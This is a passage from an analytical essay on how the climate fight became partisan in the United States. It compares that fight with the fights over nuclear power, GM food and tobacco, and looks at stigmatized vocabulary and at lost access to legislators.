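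This is strong evidence that political messages made the difference, but we can't tell from it whose messages did, because an attentive conservative in 2009 heard both Inhofe and Gore. Tesler's survey experiment is more useful here. It suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, so cues from people's own party matter too.

McCright and Dunlap give the organized campaign of denial a larger role. Merkley and Stecula reply that the campaign rarely reached the public directly. In their sample, denialists appeared in no more than 25 percent of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often, but only 16 percent of their messages denied climate change, mostly around the time of Kyoto. A count of news stories, however, may understate the campaign's reach. McCright and Dunlap name the talk-radio host Rush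 Limbaugh among the leading opponents of climate policy, and one mention by a host whom listeners trust may influence them more than ten by a stranger. Merkley and Stecula also accept that the campaign may well have influenced Republican officeholders. If it did, both accounts can be partly right, since the think tanks would have influenced politicians, who then influenced voters.

*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's views on policy. This doesn't directly contradict the experiment on climate skepticism, which concerned belief in science, but it does suggest that nobody becomes a skeptic after one news story. A gap of 50 or 60 points would need years of repeated cues, or other causes alongside them.

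Voters can also follow their leaders when those leaders reverse a position. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some Republican leaders called the virus a hoax or no worse than flu. They reversed course as deaths rose, and according to the Breakthrough Institute essay, Republican opinion shifted with them until the two parties' messages diverged again. If climate works the same way, the partisan gap will last as long as the leaders keep disagreeing in public.

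### What the cap-and-trade fight added

Gallup runs its environment survey each March, and the sponsors of Waxman-Markey published their first draft on March 31, 2009, so the table's 2009 figures predate the bill. The gap grew by 43 points between 2001 and 2026, with about 25 of those points coming by the 2009 survey and another 4 in the following year.

But the campaign for a carbon limit began before Waxman-Markey. An earlier cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate in June 2008. If we count from March 2008 to include that bill, the gap grew by 7 points in two years. Those years also included Obama's election, the financial crisis and the release of emails taken from climate researchers at a British university, which skeptics presented as proof of manipulation. So we can credit the fight with at most about 7 points by March 2010. That is about a sixth of the gap's growth since 2001.

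This looks too low given that the Republican figure fell by 13 points between 2008 and 2010, almost two-thirds of its whole decline since 2001. But the Democratic figure also fell by 6 points in those two years, and a backlash against Democrats' own bill is unlikely to explain that. Whatever caused the Democratic drop probably caused part of the Republican one too.

In *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012), Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued that job insecurity during the recession best explained the drop in belief in climate change after 2008. European opinion also moved with the economy, and they thought partisan conflict could not account for how suddenly belief fell in the United States. They predicted that belief would recover once the labor market did. In *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes towards anthropogenic climate change*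 (2018), Benegal found that exposure to economic risk made people of both parties more likely to deny climate change.

Their prediction held for the country as a whole. Unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent by 2016, and a year later worry about warming was back above its 2007 level. But Republicans did not become more worried, even though their job prospects had improved along with everyone else's. The recession therefore explains the temporary dip in average concern well, but it is a poor explanation for the partisan gap, which kept growing through the recovery.

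The parties' general drift apart explains more of the gap. Pew found that the average partisan gap on ten questions about political values, from welfare to race, rose 21 points, from 15 in 1994 to 36 in 2017. Gallup figures in the Breakthrough Institute essay show that the gap in the share of people who worry a great deal about climate grew 35 points, from 14 in 2000 to 49 in 2017. The periods don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that about three-fifths of the growth on climate would have happened on a typical issue. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) found in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that party had also become increasingly important in determining concern about the environment generally.

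That share may be too high, because climate itself may have helped divide the parties. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, describe the climate split and the wider polarization as intertwined. They quote Rand Paul, then a newly elected Republican senator, who saw international action on warming as an attack on freedom.

The fight could also have done harm that a two-year comparison misses, by fixing Republican leaders' position on climate. After 2016, independents' worry about climate averaged 16 points higher than before. If Republicans' worry had risen as much, about 31 percent of them would have worried a great deal, instead of 11 percent. It is unclear how much of that 20-point gap resulted from the 2009–2010 fight. Donald Trump, who called global warming a hoax, won the presidency in 2016 and gave Republican voters a much stronger cue than anyone had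 given them over Waxman-Markey. Without the earlier fight, the Republican Party might have resisted him more on climate, but we can't determine that from polls.

Advocates of carbon limits and the voters who agreed with them bore this cost. They had the support of a growing majority of the public but almost no Republican votes in Congress. A few Republican politicians also bore it, because they had sided with the movement and their voters now did not.

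### Nuclear power, GM food and smoking

The nuclear fight left a much smaller partisan gap than the climate fight. In a 2025 Pew survey, about seven in ten Republicans and half of Democrats favored building more nuclear plants. The gap was less than 20 points, compared with 54 on the cause of warming. Support for new plants had risen by about 15 points in both parties since 2020, while on climate the parties have moved in opposite directions since 2001.

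Republicans were more favorable to nuclear power than Democrats, so what remains of the old opposition affects reactor builders, who still find Democrats harder to persuade. Democratic politicians have supported them nonetheless. President Obama offered federal loan guarantees for new reactors in Georgia, and large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up reactor licensing.

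Seed companies faced a stigma over GM food, but it was about equally common in both parties. In 2016, the year Congress overrode Vermont's labelling law, Pew found that about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats thought GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods. California's 2012 election results fit this. Voters there rejected mandatory labels while giving Obama 60 percent of the vote, so at least roughly a fifth of his voters must have voted against labels (the figure is approximate because some people skip ballot measures).

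The GM poll is ten years old, and the political cues have changed since then. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of GM crops and pesticides, became health secretary in a Republican administration in 2025. If party leaders start to divide over GM food, a partisan gap could still open, and Republicans might well be the more skeptical party.

Tobacco control is the closest comparison to cap and trade, because its campaigners also lost a big vote in Congress. The June 1998 vote was fairly partisan: most Republican senators voted to block John McCain's tobacco bill, and only 14 joined 43 Democrats in supporting it. Yet eleven years later, at least 20 of the Senate's 40 Republicans must have been among the 79 senators who voted for the FDA law. If the 1998 defeat had turned tobacco control into a Democratic cause, so many Republican votes would have been very hard to get.

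A state referendum gives some evidence of voters' views, while votes in Congress show those of leaders. In November 2012 North Dakotans chose the Republican Mitt Romney for president with 58 percent, and on the same ballot about two-thirds of them approved a ban on smoking in indoor workplaces and bars. Even if everyone who didn't vote for Romney supported the ban, at least two in five Romney voters must have done so too. A carbon limit seems very unlikely to get similar support in North Dakota.

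### Why climate became a party marker

In climate coverage, one party's leaders sent the same message year after year, and the other party's leaders eventually sent the opposite one. Nothing similar happened in the other fights. The 1998 tobacco bill had a Republican sponsor. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, negotiated the 2016 GM disclosure law. Voters would have learned very little from the news about what Republicans or Democrats were supposed to think about GM soybeans.

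News coverage doesn't explain the difference. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, almost 60 percent of climate coverage carried messages from experts who agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with about 30 percent for GM food and under 10 percent for nuclear power. Among stories that featured an expert, about 40 percent of those on GM food and nuclear power included one who disputed the consensus, compared with only 17 percent of those on climate. If doubtful or misleading coverage were enough to split the parties, nuclear power and GM food should have split them more than climate did.

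Party leaders may have stayed ambiguous on these issues because their own supporters disagreed. Tobacco divided politicians by region as well as by party. The 2009 law's most determined opponent in the Senate was Richard Burr, a Republican from North Carolina, the leading tobacco-growing state. The only Democratic senator who voted against it was Kay Hagan, also from North Carolina. GM labelling set Democrats from farm states against Democrats allied with consumer groups. Making either issue a test of loyalty would have hurt a leader's own party.

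Climate once had a mixed coalition of this kind. Democrats from coal and manufacturing states provided many of the 44 Democratic votes against Waxman-Markey, and several large companies supported a carbon limit. The issue still became partisan, though the coalition may have slowed the process. By 2009 Democrats were divided enough to help stop a bill, but so few Republicans still supported carbon limits that the party's leaders lost almost nothing by opposing it. Mixed coalitions seem to protect an issue from becoming partisan only when both parties are internally divided on it.

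Timing does not fully explain why the partisan gap is wider on climate. The main nuclear fights took place in the 1970s and 1980s, when the parties were less polarized, which probably helped to keep the gap on nuclear power small. But the tobacco law and the Waxman-Markey carbon bill came before the same Congress under the same president, and the final Senate vote on tobacco was 15 days before the House vote on Waxman-Markey. At least half of Senate Republicans voted for the tobacco law, while 8 of the 178 House Republicans voted for Waxman-Markey. The GM labelling fights came later, when polarization was worse, and left almost no partisan gap.

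A polarized period seems to increase the cost once leaders have divided over an issue, but it does not force them to divide. This fits Patashnik's account of what parties gain from a dispute. A party benefits from keeping an issue alive when it unites the party's own supporters and splits the other side's, and GM labelling did neither.

McCright and Dunlap would give more weight to ideology. A carbon limit reaches into the whole economy and may require an international treaty, so people who care about free markets and national sovereignty object to it more than to a rule about cigarettes. This helps explain which side the Republican Party took. It explains the size of the partisan gap less well, because conservatives in other countries also like markets, and Tesler did not find the American pattern there.

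A cause is also less likely to become partisan if it needs one law rather than many. After 2009 the FDA could regulate tobacco without going back to Congress for new authority, so senators had fewer occasions to fight about it in public. Climate advocates kept needing new votes on emissions, subsidies and treaties, and each vote gave party leaders another chance to remind voters which side they were on. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it against the other explanations.

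Public opinion is easiest to move when an issue is new and complicated. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, abortion has been debated for so long that leaders have trouble changing anyone's view of it. Tesler's experiment indicated that even a growing consensus in Congress would not reduce doubts about evolution. Opinion on climate was open to influence in the 1990s because few people had settled views. AI policy is at a similar stage for many voters, so its advocates probably have more to gain from sponsors in both parties now than after a decade of partisan bills.

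## Stigmatized vocabulary

Leaders can also give a party cue by what they call something. An American who heard a senator say "cap and tax" in 2009 could guess the senator's party without knowing anything about emission permits.

Words tend to become stigmatized in a similar way. Opponents repeatedly link a word to a cost or a fear. People who used to say it freely find that it now starts arguments, so they switch to another word. After that, the public hears the old word almost only in opponents' attacks.

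How much harm a stigmatized term does depends on what people dislike. If they dislike only the word, renaming restores support. If they dislike what the thing does or who is behind it, the new name will become stigmatized too once they work out what it refers to. Support can jump on the first day in either case, so to tell them apart we have to measure it after opponents have had time to explain the new name.

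### The word "tax"

*Just Don't Say The T-Word*, in The New Republic, describes experiments by three Columbia University psychologists on how much one word can matter. The psychologists asked 245 people to choose between cheaper and more expensive versions of four products, such as a flight from New York to Los Angeles for $345 or $352. The extra money would pay for reducing carbon dioxide. Some participants read that the surcharge was a "carbon tax" and the others that it was a "carbon offset".

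| Share choosing the more expensive product | "Offset" (%) | "Tax" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56 | 50 |
| Independents | 49 | 28 |
| Republicans | 53 | 13 |

Only about 30 Republicans saw each label, and the two groups read slightly different explanations of the surcharge. To fix the second problem, the psychologists ran a new experiment with 337 people and changed only the word. Republicans' willingness to pay more for a flight fell from 58 percent under "offset" to 26 percent under "tax", while Democrats' barely changed, from 64 to 62 percent.

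Participants also wrote down their thoughts as they decided. Republicans who read "tax" tended to start with reasons to buy the cheaper ticket, and people usually think of more reasons for whichever option they consider first. In a third experiment, the psychologists told people which side to consider first. When people followed an order that was unnatural for them, the party difference disappeared. But fewer than half of the Republicans who read "tax" managed to start with arguments for paying it.

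In these experiments the stigma attached only to the word, since everyone was considering the same seven dollars. But nobody told the participants that a compulsory offset is a tax, as somebody in Congress certainly would. The experiments also ended before the House voted on Waxman-Markey. Many Republicans already disliked the word "tax", so opponents of a carbon limit could attach an existing fear to it rather than create a new one.

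### "Cap and trade" becomes "cap and tax"

According to KPBS (2010), the phrase "cap and trade" dates from the mid-1990s, and Republicans had earlier embraced the idea as a way to break a deadlock over pollution. It appealed to Washington partly because it wasn't called a tax. Its supporters never settled on one name. The American Spectator's *It's a Duck* quotes a trade publication's list of alternatives, including "cap and invest", which Edward Markey preferred, and "cap and dividend".

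Opponents began renaming cap and trade as soon as the House bill appeared. Senate Republicans tried "energy tax" in March 2009. By mid-May Republicans were saying "cap and tax" and "light switch tax" (E&E Daily, *GOP strategy for House markup includes 200+ amendments*, 2009). In a House speech on June 2, one opponent called the bill "a cap-and-tax bill", as if that were its ordinary name (Congressional Record, 2009). In October two Republican senators presented a report that called it a "$3.6 trillion gas tax", while aides beside them wore matching stickers (Streetsblog USA, 2009).

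Supporters were already avoiding the phrase. At the start of October, Senator John Kerry proposed "pollution reduction and investment" instead. Audubon reported him as saying that "cap and trade" "means nothing to people". The new name failed immediately. *Forget 'cap and trade,' it's now all about PRI* (2009), a news report carried by Carbon News, called it "just another name for cap and trade". On March 31, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the administration would stop using the old term. In *Cap-and-Whatever* (2010), Kilgore, whose think tank had been an early supporter of the policy, noted that the proposal itself did not seem to have changed.

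When Kerry introduced a new bill with Senator Joe Lieberman that May, an opposing statement published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee called it "the same old cap-and-trade scheme" and listed four earlier bills going back to 2003. The politicians whose votes Kerry needed objected to the policy itself, because any version of the bill would have raised energy prices.

Supporters of carbon limits were still avoiding the phrase "cap and trade" long afterwards. Washington State passed a similar system in 2021 under the name "cap and invest", and California, which had run a "cap-and-trade" program for more than a decade, renamed it "cap-and-invest" in 2025. Opponents called Washington's system a hidden gas tax and forced a repeal vote in November 2024, but about 62 percent of voters chose to keep it. The result shows that a limit on emissions can survive being called a tax where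 voters are otherwise sympathetic. It doesn't prove that the new name helped, because Washington is a Democratic state and the system pays for visible local projects.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

In spring 2009, while the House was working on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the world's temperature had been changing over the past century (*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, 2011). They randomly assigned respondents to a question that called this either "global warming" or "climate change". Among Republicans, 44 percent believed in global warming and 60 percent in climate change. Democrats gave almost the same answer to both, at about 87 and 86 percent, so the partisan gap was 43 points with "global warming" and 26 with "climate change".

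The researchers also counted pages on think tanks' websites. Nine of the 12 conservative think tanks used "global warming" more often, and ten of the 14 liberal ones used "climate change" more often. This pattern is consistent with liberals dropping a damaged phrase that conservatives kept. But seven years earlier the Republican consultant Frank Luntz had advised his own party to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening, so opponents can evidently disagree about which term suits them.

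The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) points out a flaw in the experiment. The "global warming" group read that temperatures may have been "going up", while the others read only that they may have been "changing". Someone could reasonably accept the second claim and doubt the first. A 2012 replication kept this difference in wording, but a 2016 replication removed it and still found an effect among Republicans.

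| Survey | Republicans who believe in "global warming" (%) | Republicans who believe in "climate change" (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 44.0 | 60.2 | 16.2 |
| Summer 2012 | 46.2 | 59.1 | 12.9 |
| October 2016 | 65.5 | 74.4 | 8.9 |

The decline may not be real, because the 2009 and 2016 differences each have a margin of error of about seven points and the question changed. If it is real, the difference halves every eight or nine years.

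Two later studies found that the wording had no effect on belief. Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, published their plan in advance and repeated the original procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. About 88.8 percent believed in climate change and 88.0 percent in global warming, and the phrase made no difference among conservatives either. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) also reports no effect on belief. In a 2021 telephone survey of 30 European countries, however, slightly more people believed in "climate change", though voters on the left and right reacted alike to the two phrases.

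The effect also depends on the question. In 2014 the sociologist Riley Dunlap used a Gallup poll to ask how serious a problem "global warming" or "climate change" was. Roughly three in ten people said it was not a real problem, whichever phrase they heard (Mother Jones, *It Doesn't Matter Whether You Call It "Global Warming" or "Climate Change"*, 2014).

"Global warming" may have lost its stigma among Republicans, or "climate change" may have acquired one. The table fits the first explanation somewhat better because belief rose under both names, but the 2016 survey didn't let people answer "not sure", which probably raised both figures. Either way, the better phrase left most of the partisan gap in place even in 2009, and by 2020 climate campaigners could expect little from choosing it.

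### "Nuclear" leaves the hospital

The most successful renaming happened in medicine. In the 1970s, physicists and chemists learned to image the inside of the body with nuclear magnetic resonance. "Nuclear" refers to the nuclei of atoms in the patient, mostly hydrogen, which respond to a strong magnet and radio waves. The scanner uses no radioactive material and exposes nobody to the kind of radiation people fear from reactors.

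Hospitals began buying nuclear magnetic resonance scanners in the early 1980s, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. Doctors worried that the word "nuclear" would frighten patients, and by the middle of the decade most American radiologists were saying "magnetic resonance imaging", or MRI. They also dropped the word because this made it easier to argue that the machines belonged to radiology departments and not to nuclear medicine, a separate specialty that, unlike MRI, uses radioactive substances. Chemists, who don't treat patients, kept the name "nuclear magnetic resonance" for the same physics.

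Americans now have tens of millions of MRI scans a year, and hospitals have almost stopped using the old name, nuclear magnetic resonance. Only the word "nuclear" was stigmatized, and the new name was if anything less misleading to patients. Nobody had much reason to restore the old name, since the antinuclear movement was fighting reactors, not hospital scanners. Reactor builders couldn't have escaped the stigma by renaming their product, because it would still have produced radioactive waste and campaigners would have said so.

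Hospitals and scanner makers therefore bore a small and short-lived cost from a fight in which they had no part.

### From "GMO" to "bioengineered"

Companies wanted a new name for GM food, while campaigners wanted to keep the old one. Polls from 2013 to 2015 found that about nine in ten Americans supported labeling GM food, according to *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!*. Food companies feared that shoppers would read any label as a warning. In July 2016, President Obama signed a national labeling law that replaced Vermont's, after it passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117.

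The new law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" food, using a word that few shoppers knew. The US Department of Agriculture announced the detailed rules in December 2018, with an implementation date of January 2020, and disclosure became compulsory in January 2022. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* explains that companies can disclose with text or a symbol on the package, or with the scannable code. The department exempted highly refined sugars and oils in which tests could no longer detect modified genes, so "bioengineered" covered less than most people mean by "GMO".

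Campaigners and some food retailers sued, arguing that the unfamiliar word would confuse shoppers, but a federal judge let it stand in 2022. "GMO" has stayed on thousands of packages because companies pay to certify their products as "Non-GMO". These companies' sales depend partly on people continuing to dislike the word, so they have a commercial reason to renew the stigma even when nobody is campaigning for a law.

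British and EU lawmakers have chosen new terms for newer methods. A 2023 British law uses the term "precision bred" for certain gene-edited plants and animals, and the EU's new rules for gene-edited crops use "new genomic techniques". These terms mark a real difference, because they exclude older crops that carry genes from unrelated species. They also help seed companies avoid those crops' reputation.

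It is too early to say whether "bioengineered" has taken on the stigma of "GMO". *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* suggests waiting until shoppers recognize the new word as well as they recognized "GMO", and then comparing their reactions. That seems right, because indifference to an unfamiliar word doesn't show whether people accept what it describes.

### Opposition to GM food in Vermont

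In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) found that naming the technology openly on Vermont's short-lived labels reduced the stigma instead of worsening it. They combined 7,871 survey responses from before and after the labels appeared, and compared the change in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19 percent.

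Vermonters told telephone interviewers whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply. People elsewhere answered an online question about whether GM food worried them as a health hazard. Both scales run from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for more opposition or concern. The comparison is valid only if the difference between the questions had a constant effect.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Difference |
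|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The 19 percent comes from a calculation that allows separate trends for Vermont and the rest of the country. A simple comparison of the averages before and after gives a relative fall of 0.28 points, or about 7 percent of Vermont's earlier level.

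Much of that fall depends on the March 2016 survey. The Senate was then debating a bill to override Vermont's law, which may have temporarily stirred up opposition to GM food. By March 2017 the difference between Vermont and the rest of the country was almost the same as in March 2014. Labels may have been disappearing from shelves by then, so the rebound doesn't prove that the labels had no effect. But the fall is weak evidence for a lasting decline in the stigma.

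However, opposition in Vermont was lower in both surveys after the labels appeared than in any survey before, contrary to the companies' prediction that labels would frighten people. Lusk guessed, in an article by Wallheimer for Purdue University, that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine. If so, companies that had spent heavily to keep the information off their packages were prolonging the opposition.

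### "Nanny state" and "smokers' rights"

Tobacco campaigners faced labels that described them rather than their policy. The British Conservative politician Iain Macleod popularized "nanny state" in a magazine column in 1965, and opponents of smoking restrictions later used it to accuse health officials of treating adults like children. A movement can rename a bill more easily than it can stop others from labeling the movement itself, as AI safety advocates have found with "doomer".

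"Smokers' rights" was more of an organized project. The cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds began setting up local smokers' rights groups in the late 1980s, and in 1993 Philip Morris paid for a national one, the National Smokers Alliance. The phrase turned a dispute between health groups and companies into one between officials and ordinary citizens. Anti-smoking campaigners answered with "nonsmokers' rights", a phrase they had used since the 1970s, and put more emphasis on waiters and office workers who had to breathe other people's smoke. This was a good reply to the charge of nannying, because it justified restrictions by the harm smoking did to others rather than to smokers themselves.

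The National Smokers Alliance closed around the end of the 1990s, and the slogan lost most of its influence as more states banned smoking indoors. But by then more than half the states had passed laws that stop employers from refusing to hire people because they smoke. Most of those laws are still in force and, like Ontario's freeze on wind power, have outlasted the campaign behind them.

"Nanny state" has lasted much longer. In April 2024, some Conservative MPs in Britain still complained about nannying when they opposed a bill to ban tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008. The House of Commons backed the bill at that stage by 383 votes to 67. In the United States, the share of adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022. It might have fallen faster without these labels, but they didn't stop tobacco control.

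The "nanny state" label may have hurt other health campaigners more. When New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, proposed a limit on the size of sugary drinks in 2012, an industry-funded group bought a newspaper advertisement that showed him dressed as a nanny. Courts later struck down the limit because the city's health board had exceeded its powers, so we can't blame the label for that defeat. But the soft-drink industry could use an argument that tobacco's defenders had spent decades making familiar.

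### What renaming costs

A movement that changes its vocabulary loses some recognition. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. About 70 percent were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65 percent for "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and 48 percent for "climate justice", according to National Observer (2024). People were generally less concerned when they didn't know the term. Some of the drop for "climate justice" is probably because "justice" adds a political claim that not everyone accepts. But "crisis" and "emergency" didn't increase concern, although activists had promoted them for that purpose.

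A new name can also make the message less clear. *Shifting views* found that people were more likely to attribute "climate change" than "global warming" to natural causes. A phrase that suggests natural causes works against a campaign to limit human emissions.

Opponents can also portray a new name as an attempt at concealment. Talking Points Memo quotes Representative Paul Broun, a Georgia Republican, calling Waxman-Markey "just another disguise". Skeptics have said the same about the term "climate change". In January 2014 Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that cold weather had forced "hoaxsters" to adopt it. Luntz's memo undermines this account, but the accusation can help opponents even when it is inaccurate. Each new name lets them talk about the movement's honesty, which is usually a better subject for them than pollution.

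These drawbacks would be acceptable for a large gain in support, but the gains now look small. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) tested ten terms on 6,132 people, first in 63 countries and then again in the United States, and the choice of term did not affect what people were willing to do. Renaming makes most sense early, before the public knows the old name, and when the new name is more accurate. Once a bill's opponents know what it would do, its sponsors will probably gain more by changing what people object to than by renaming it.

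## Lost access to legislators and agencies

A bill needs legislators who will introduce it, bargain over it and vote for it. A movement can lose access to policymakers in three ways. Voters can remove its allies from office. Its allies can stay in office but renounce their earlier support. Or a legislature or court can take away the power to act from a city council or agency that still agrees with the movement.

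These losses probably last for different lengths of time. A politician who recanted under pressure can change his mind again once the pressure ends, and a defeated one may have a friendlier successor within a few elections. A decision that closes a venue, like Ontario's freeze on wind power, lasts until somebody reverses it.

### The 2010 primaries

Mike Castle of Delaware was one of the eight House Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey. He was the favorite for a vacant Senate seat in 2010 but lost the Republican primary to Christine O'Donnell, a little-known candidate with Tea Party support, who then lost the general election. Skocpol argues that defeats like Castle's intimidated every Republican who might have compromised.

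Bob Inglis of South Carolina, often mentioned alongside Castle, is a less clear case. Inglis lost his primary runoff with 29 percent of the vote. He had voted against Waxman-Markey, though he accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax with an equal cut in payroll taxes. He had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which angered many of the same voters. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, who did not support carbon limits, lost his party's nomination the same year. Tea Party voters were punishing compromise in general, so they would probably have removed some of these men even without a climate bill.

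Of the other seven Republicans who had voted for Waxman-Markey, five won re-election to the House. John McHugh of New York had left Congress to become Obama's secretary of the army. Mark Kirk of Illinois won a Senate seat after promising to vote against cap and trade if it came up again. The movement therefore lost very few votes through election defeats, and far more because other Republicans saw what had happened to Castle.

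In 2003 and 2005, John McCain sponsored bills to cap emissions. In 2010 he faced a primary challenge from J.D. Hayworth, a conservative talk-radio host, and he would not help with a Senate version of Waxman-Markey. He told the head of the Environmental Defense Fund that he might reconsider if Obama approached him personally, an explanation that Skocpol finds "thoroughly implausible". McCain won the primary and did not go back to sponsoring carbon limits. But in 2017, with his next election more than five years away, he cast one of the votes that saved a rule on methane leaks from public land.

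Fred Upton of Michigan was in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most climate bills. To keep his place, according to Skocpol, he renounced his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem. He also joined Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the billionaire Koch brothers, in lawsuits to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases. Party leaders decide who chairs a committee, so they can discipline a member even when his voters are happy with him.

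From 2008 Americans for Prosperity also asked politicians to sign a pledge to oppose any climate legislation that raised government revenue overall. Many of the Republicans who took over the key House committees in 2011 had signed pledges against cap and trade. A pledge makes it harder for a politician to return to his old view, because he would be breaking a written promise.

The threat of a primary challenge continued after the 2010 elections. According to Skocpol, all but about half a dozen of the House Republicans elected in 2012 held seats where they feared a challenge only from the right. Each election gave them another reason to avoid the issue.

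### Republican opposition before 2009

Skocpol believes Republican opposition had hardened long before Waxman-Markey. If so, the bill mostly brought out hostility that already existed, and most of the lost access is not a backlash cost.

Her best evidence is the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard. The gap between the average scores of Democrats and Republicans in Congress was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. More than three-quarters of that growth came in the first ten years, when Congress was nowhere near passing a carbon limit.

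Skocpol also points out that McCain's scores from 2007 to 2009 were lower than those of the Republican leadership, which suggests that he had abandoned the environmentalists before the fight began. But McCain missed every vote the League scored in 2007 because he was running for president, and the League counts a missed vote as a vote against the environment. Mitt Romney is a better example of an early shift, since he had seemed open to cap and trade as governor of Massachusetts and turned against it during the 2008 presidential primaries.

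The scorecard may also be the wrong measure. Republicans' average scores were so low by the mid-2000s that they had little room to fall, and a party average barely changes when its last few dissenters stop dissenting. Those dissenters mattered most to the movement because the bill's sponsors needed a handful of Republican votes. Democrats and their independent allies held 59 Senate seats in July 2010, and some of them opposed the bill.

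Seven Republican senators voted in June 2008 to advance the cap-and-trade bill that failed that month, and two years later none would support its successor. Turnover, rather than backlash, seems to explain much of this change. Five of the seven had left the Senate by September 2009. Three had lost to Democrats, one had retired and one had resigned. Only Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine remained, and Collins cosponsored a different carbon cap in December 2009 that would have returned most of the money to households. Voting for the 2008 bill also carried little political risk, because everyone knew that President Bush would veto it.

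In a reply to Skocpol on the environmental news site Grist, the journalist David Roberts agreed that the radicalization of the Republican Party was the main cause of the bill's defeat. He thought she exaggerated how obvious this radicalization was in 2006 and 2007, when many people expected a more moderate period. He also thought the bill would have passed if there had been no filibuster or if the recession had come later. Skocpol answered there that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing climate legislation with 51 votes. If she is right, abolishing the filibuster would have required overcoming opposition from many Democrats.

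Skocpol's claim holds up for most Republicans, who were already out of reach before 2009, but it is weaker for the few who were still negotiating. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina worked on a Senate bill until the spring of 2010, and Upton did not recant until that December. The movement probably lost only a few potential Republican votes in the Senate because of the fight and the Tea Party's anger about the bailout and the health law, but under the 60-vote rule that was enough to keep it from passing a bill there.

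### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

After environmental groups lost access to Congress, they turned to the EPA. They had good access to it under Obama, and in 2015 the agency issued limits on carbon from power plants. The Supreme Court suspended those limits in 2016, before they took effect, and ruled in 2022 that the agency could not regulate in that way. Access to an agency also depends on who is president. Environmental groups lost most of theirs in 2017, regained it in 2021 and lost it again in 2025.

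The climate movement got its law in 2022 after giving up on Republican support. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster. The Senate approved it 51 to 50 on August 7, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. No Republican in either house voted for it. Its sponsors focused on persuading Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, whose vote they needed.

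Provisions passed through reconciliation must also mainly concern taxes and spending, so a binding limit on the whole economy's emissions, like the one in Waxman-Markey, would have been very hard to include. So even after twelve years, the movement had not recovered the access it needed for its original policy.

Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of the act. Their budget law of July 2025 also passed the Senate 51 to 50, this time with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. It ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and those for home energy improvements at the end of the year. Wind and solar projects lost their credits unless developers started building by July 4, 2026, or finished by the end of 2027. The law left credits for nuclear and geothermal power and batteries in place for longer.

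Democrats had hoped that money for factories and power plants in Republican districts would win the law some Republican defenders. It won a few, but their support was weak. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders not to repeal all the energy credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill in 2025, and neither had signed the letter. A few Republican senators did help wind and solar developers get the extra year to start building, including both senators from Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind. But a climate group asking for a carbon limit would not have had the access that these developers had.

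In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles. Environmental groups sued. If they lose, they may find it hard to get new climate rules from the EPA without a new law, even under a sympathetic president.

One important exception to this partisan pattern came in December 2020, when Congress voted to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85 percent over about fifteen years. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was a leading sponsor, and Trump signed the law. The EPA gives companies a shrinking number of tradable allowances, so this is cap and trade for one family of gases. American chemical companies wanted the law because they sold the replacements. Hardly any voters had heard of hydrofluorocarbons,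 and party leaders had not made the issue a test of loyalty.

### The McCain tobacco bill and the movement's split

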